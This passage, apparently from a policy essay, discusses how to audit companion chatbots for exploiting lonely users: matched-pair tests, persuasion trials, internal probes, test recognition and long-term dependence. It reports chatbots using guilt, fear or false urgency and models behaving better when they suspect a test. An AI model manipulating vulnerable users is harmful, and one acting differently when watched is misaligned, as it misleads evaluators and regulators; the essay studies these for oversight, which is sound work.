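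It is also unclear which of these two chatbots treated vulnerable users better. Chu and colleagues regard follow-up questions as good support because they help people think through a problem. A matched-pair test that counts pressure to disclose might count the same questions against Replika. Whether the questions are good for users depends on what the chatbot asks about and what the company does with the answers, and transcripts do not show what the company does.

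A developer can work on a much larger scale. *Who's in Charge?* used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About one in 300, or roughly 5,000, showed signs of severe vulnerability. That is over eight times the 590 needed to compare one group with another. But for privacy reasons the researchers looked only at single conversations, so they could not see whether a user came to depend on Claude over several weeks.

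Even in a large review of real conversations, lonely users may raise different subjects from other users, and so get different replies for reasons unrelated to their loneliness. A matched pair rules this out by keeping the subject the same.

### Trials with people

Transcripts show what a chatbot tried, but measuring whether it worked requires human participants. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to change participants' minds about public policies, investments or food supplements. For some participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear or false urgency. For others, they gave it a hidden goal but did not tell it to manipulate.

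In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers asked for such tactics, and 8.8% did when they didn't ask. Yet participants' beliefs and actions often changed by about the same amount in both cases, and appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict harm. But if a rule forbids attempts at manipulation, trying to make a lonely person feel guilty breaks it even when the attempt fails.

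The experiments did not compare lonely participants with others, and Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship and vulnerable groups to future work. A trial that made this comparison would have to be large. Suppose a sales tactic raises purchases from 5% to 8% among people who are not lonely and from 5% to 11% among lonely people. Detecting the extra 3 points with 80% power would take about 2,300 people in each of four groups (lonely or not, with or without the tactic). The total of 9,300 is nearly as many as in all nine of the Google DeepMind experiments.

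Universities and companies can run such trials, but ethics rules limit what they can test. Researchers can ask participants to risk a small bonus, as Akbulut and colleagues did, but not their savings. A tactic that works on a $1 bonus may fail when much more money is at stake. People may also resist an unfamiliar chatbot in an experiment but give in to a companion chatbot they have used for a year.

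### Probes of the model's internal state

Developers can run a probe for user loneliness on their own models, and anyone can run one on an open model. But a model may encode a user's loneliness without acting on it, so the probe's accuracy is weak evidence of exploitation.

A better test would strengthen the model's internal representation of a lonely user, leave the conversation unchanged, and count the model's sales offers and its pleas for the user to stay. This run and an unaltered one would form an unusually clean matched pair, because the conversation would be identical in both. Chen and colleagues did something similar with socioeconomic status. The change might push the model into a state that no real conversation produces. The probe used to find the representation may also confuse loneliness with sadness, in which case the experiment would not isolate the effect of loneliness.

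### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better than usual if it infers that it might be in a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous runs in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of other hazardous runs. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. In one run, a model acted unsafely even after writing that it was probably in a test.

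A model's ability to recognize tests could distort a matched-pair test in particular, because a user who says he is lonely and then asks about a subscription may look like a test. Suppose a model exploits 5% of lonely users and 5% of other users, but always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 60% of the lonely scripts and 20% of the ordinary ones, the measured rates will be 2% and 4%. The model would appear to treat lonely users better, even though it exploits both groups at the same rate when it doesn't suspect a test.

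No model's output in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit mentioned recognising a test, but a model can recognise one without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that recognition affects some conclusions more than others. If a model exploits a lonely user in a test, the test still shows that it can. An estimate of how often it does so is less reliable, and a claim that it stays below a safe limit could be entirely wrong. Failing a matched-pair test is therefore stronger evidence than passing one.

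Realistic material improves these tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method in which developers take real conversations, remove identifying details and have a new model write the next reply. Models then suspect a test about as rarely as they do in normal use. A developer could build matched pairs from such conversations by changing only the sentence in which the user mentions being lonely. Outsiders could do the same with donated transcripts.

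### Harm that builds over months

As Roeingh points out, dependence can grow out of messages that are each harmless, so auditors cannot detect it by grading replies one at a time, however many they collect. They can run a year of conversations with simulated users in an afternoon, which could show that a chatbot becomes clingier over time. But simulated users have no friends to lose touch with, so such a test could not show that anyone becomes dependent on the chatbot.

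Trials long enough to show dependence are rare, and a 12-month study that De Freitas cites had no comparison group without AI. One quicker approach is to have existing users stop using chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that people who stopped using AI became less lonely and had more social contact, with no detectable change in mood or general well-being. This approach can reveal the effects of a long habit within weeks, but the study covered AI use in general, so it cannot show which chatbot features were responsible or whether any company exploited its users.

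Companies are best placed to answer that question. They could randomly give some users a version without emotional pleas or relationship-based offers, then compare the two groups' spending, time in the app and contact with friends six months later. Many companies already test new features on random groups of users, so they would mainly need to add a longer follow-up and a few survey questions. The monitoring that the proposed EU KIDS Act would require could include such comparisons, but only for services that minors can use.

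### Auditors' access and what they can check now

Outsiders can test a live product by using it, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they said goodbye to six companion apps. They created a new Replika profile for every conversation, which kept the conversations separate but meant they could not see how Replika responds to someone who has used it for months. Other audits use the developers' programming interfaces, which are easier to automate but leave out parts of the product, such as subscription screens and sales banners. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not reflect the memory, instructions and safety filters in the consumer versions.

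Donated transcripts include the real product's replies, but not everything that shaped them. Chu and colleagues could not see how users had set up the 112 Character.AI characters in their data, so they could not tell whether a reply reflected the company's choices or a user's. Donors also choose what to share, and people who are ashamed of how much they spent on a companion may well withhold those conversations.

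| Part of a non-exploitation duty | Outside auditors | The company |
|---|---|---|
| No guilt, threats or relationship-based sales offers | Can check now on the live product | Can check now |
| No extra pressure on users who say they are lonely | Can check now with matched pairs | Can check now, including in real conversations |
| No extra pressure on users whose loneliness the system infers | Can check only in part, mainly with open models | Can check in part, with probes and real conversations |
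| No emotional dependence over months | Cannot check without the company's data | Could check with long randomised comparisons |

A regulator could therefore require the first two checks today. Each needs at most a few thousand conversations, unless the differences are very small, and an outside auditor can repeat both without seeing private data. To enforce the rest of the duty, regulators would need to give independent researchers access to companies' records and experiments while protecting the users in them.
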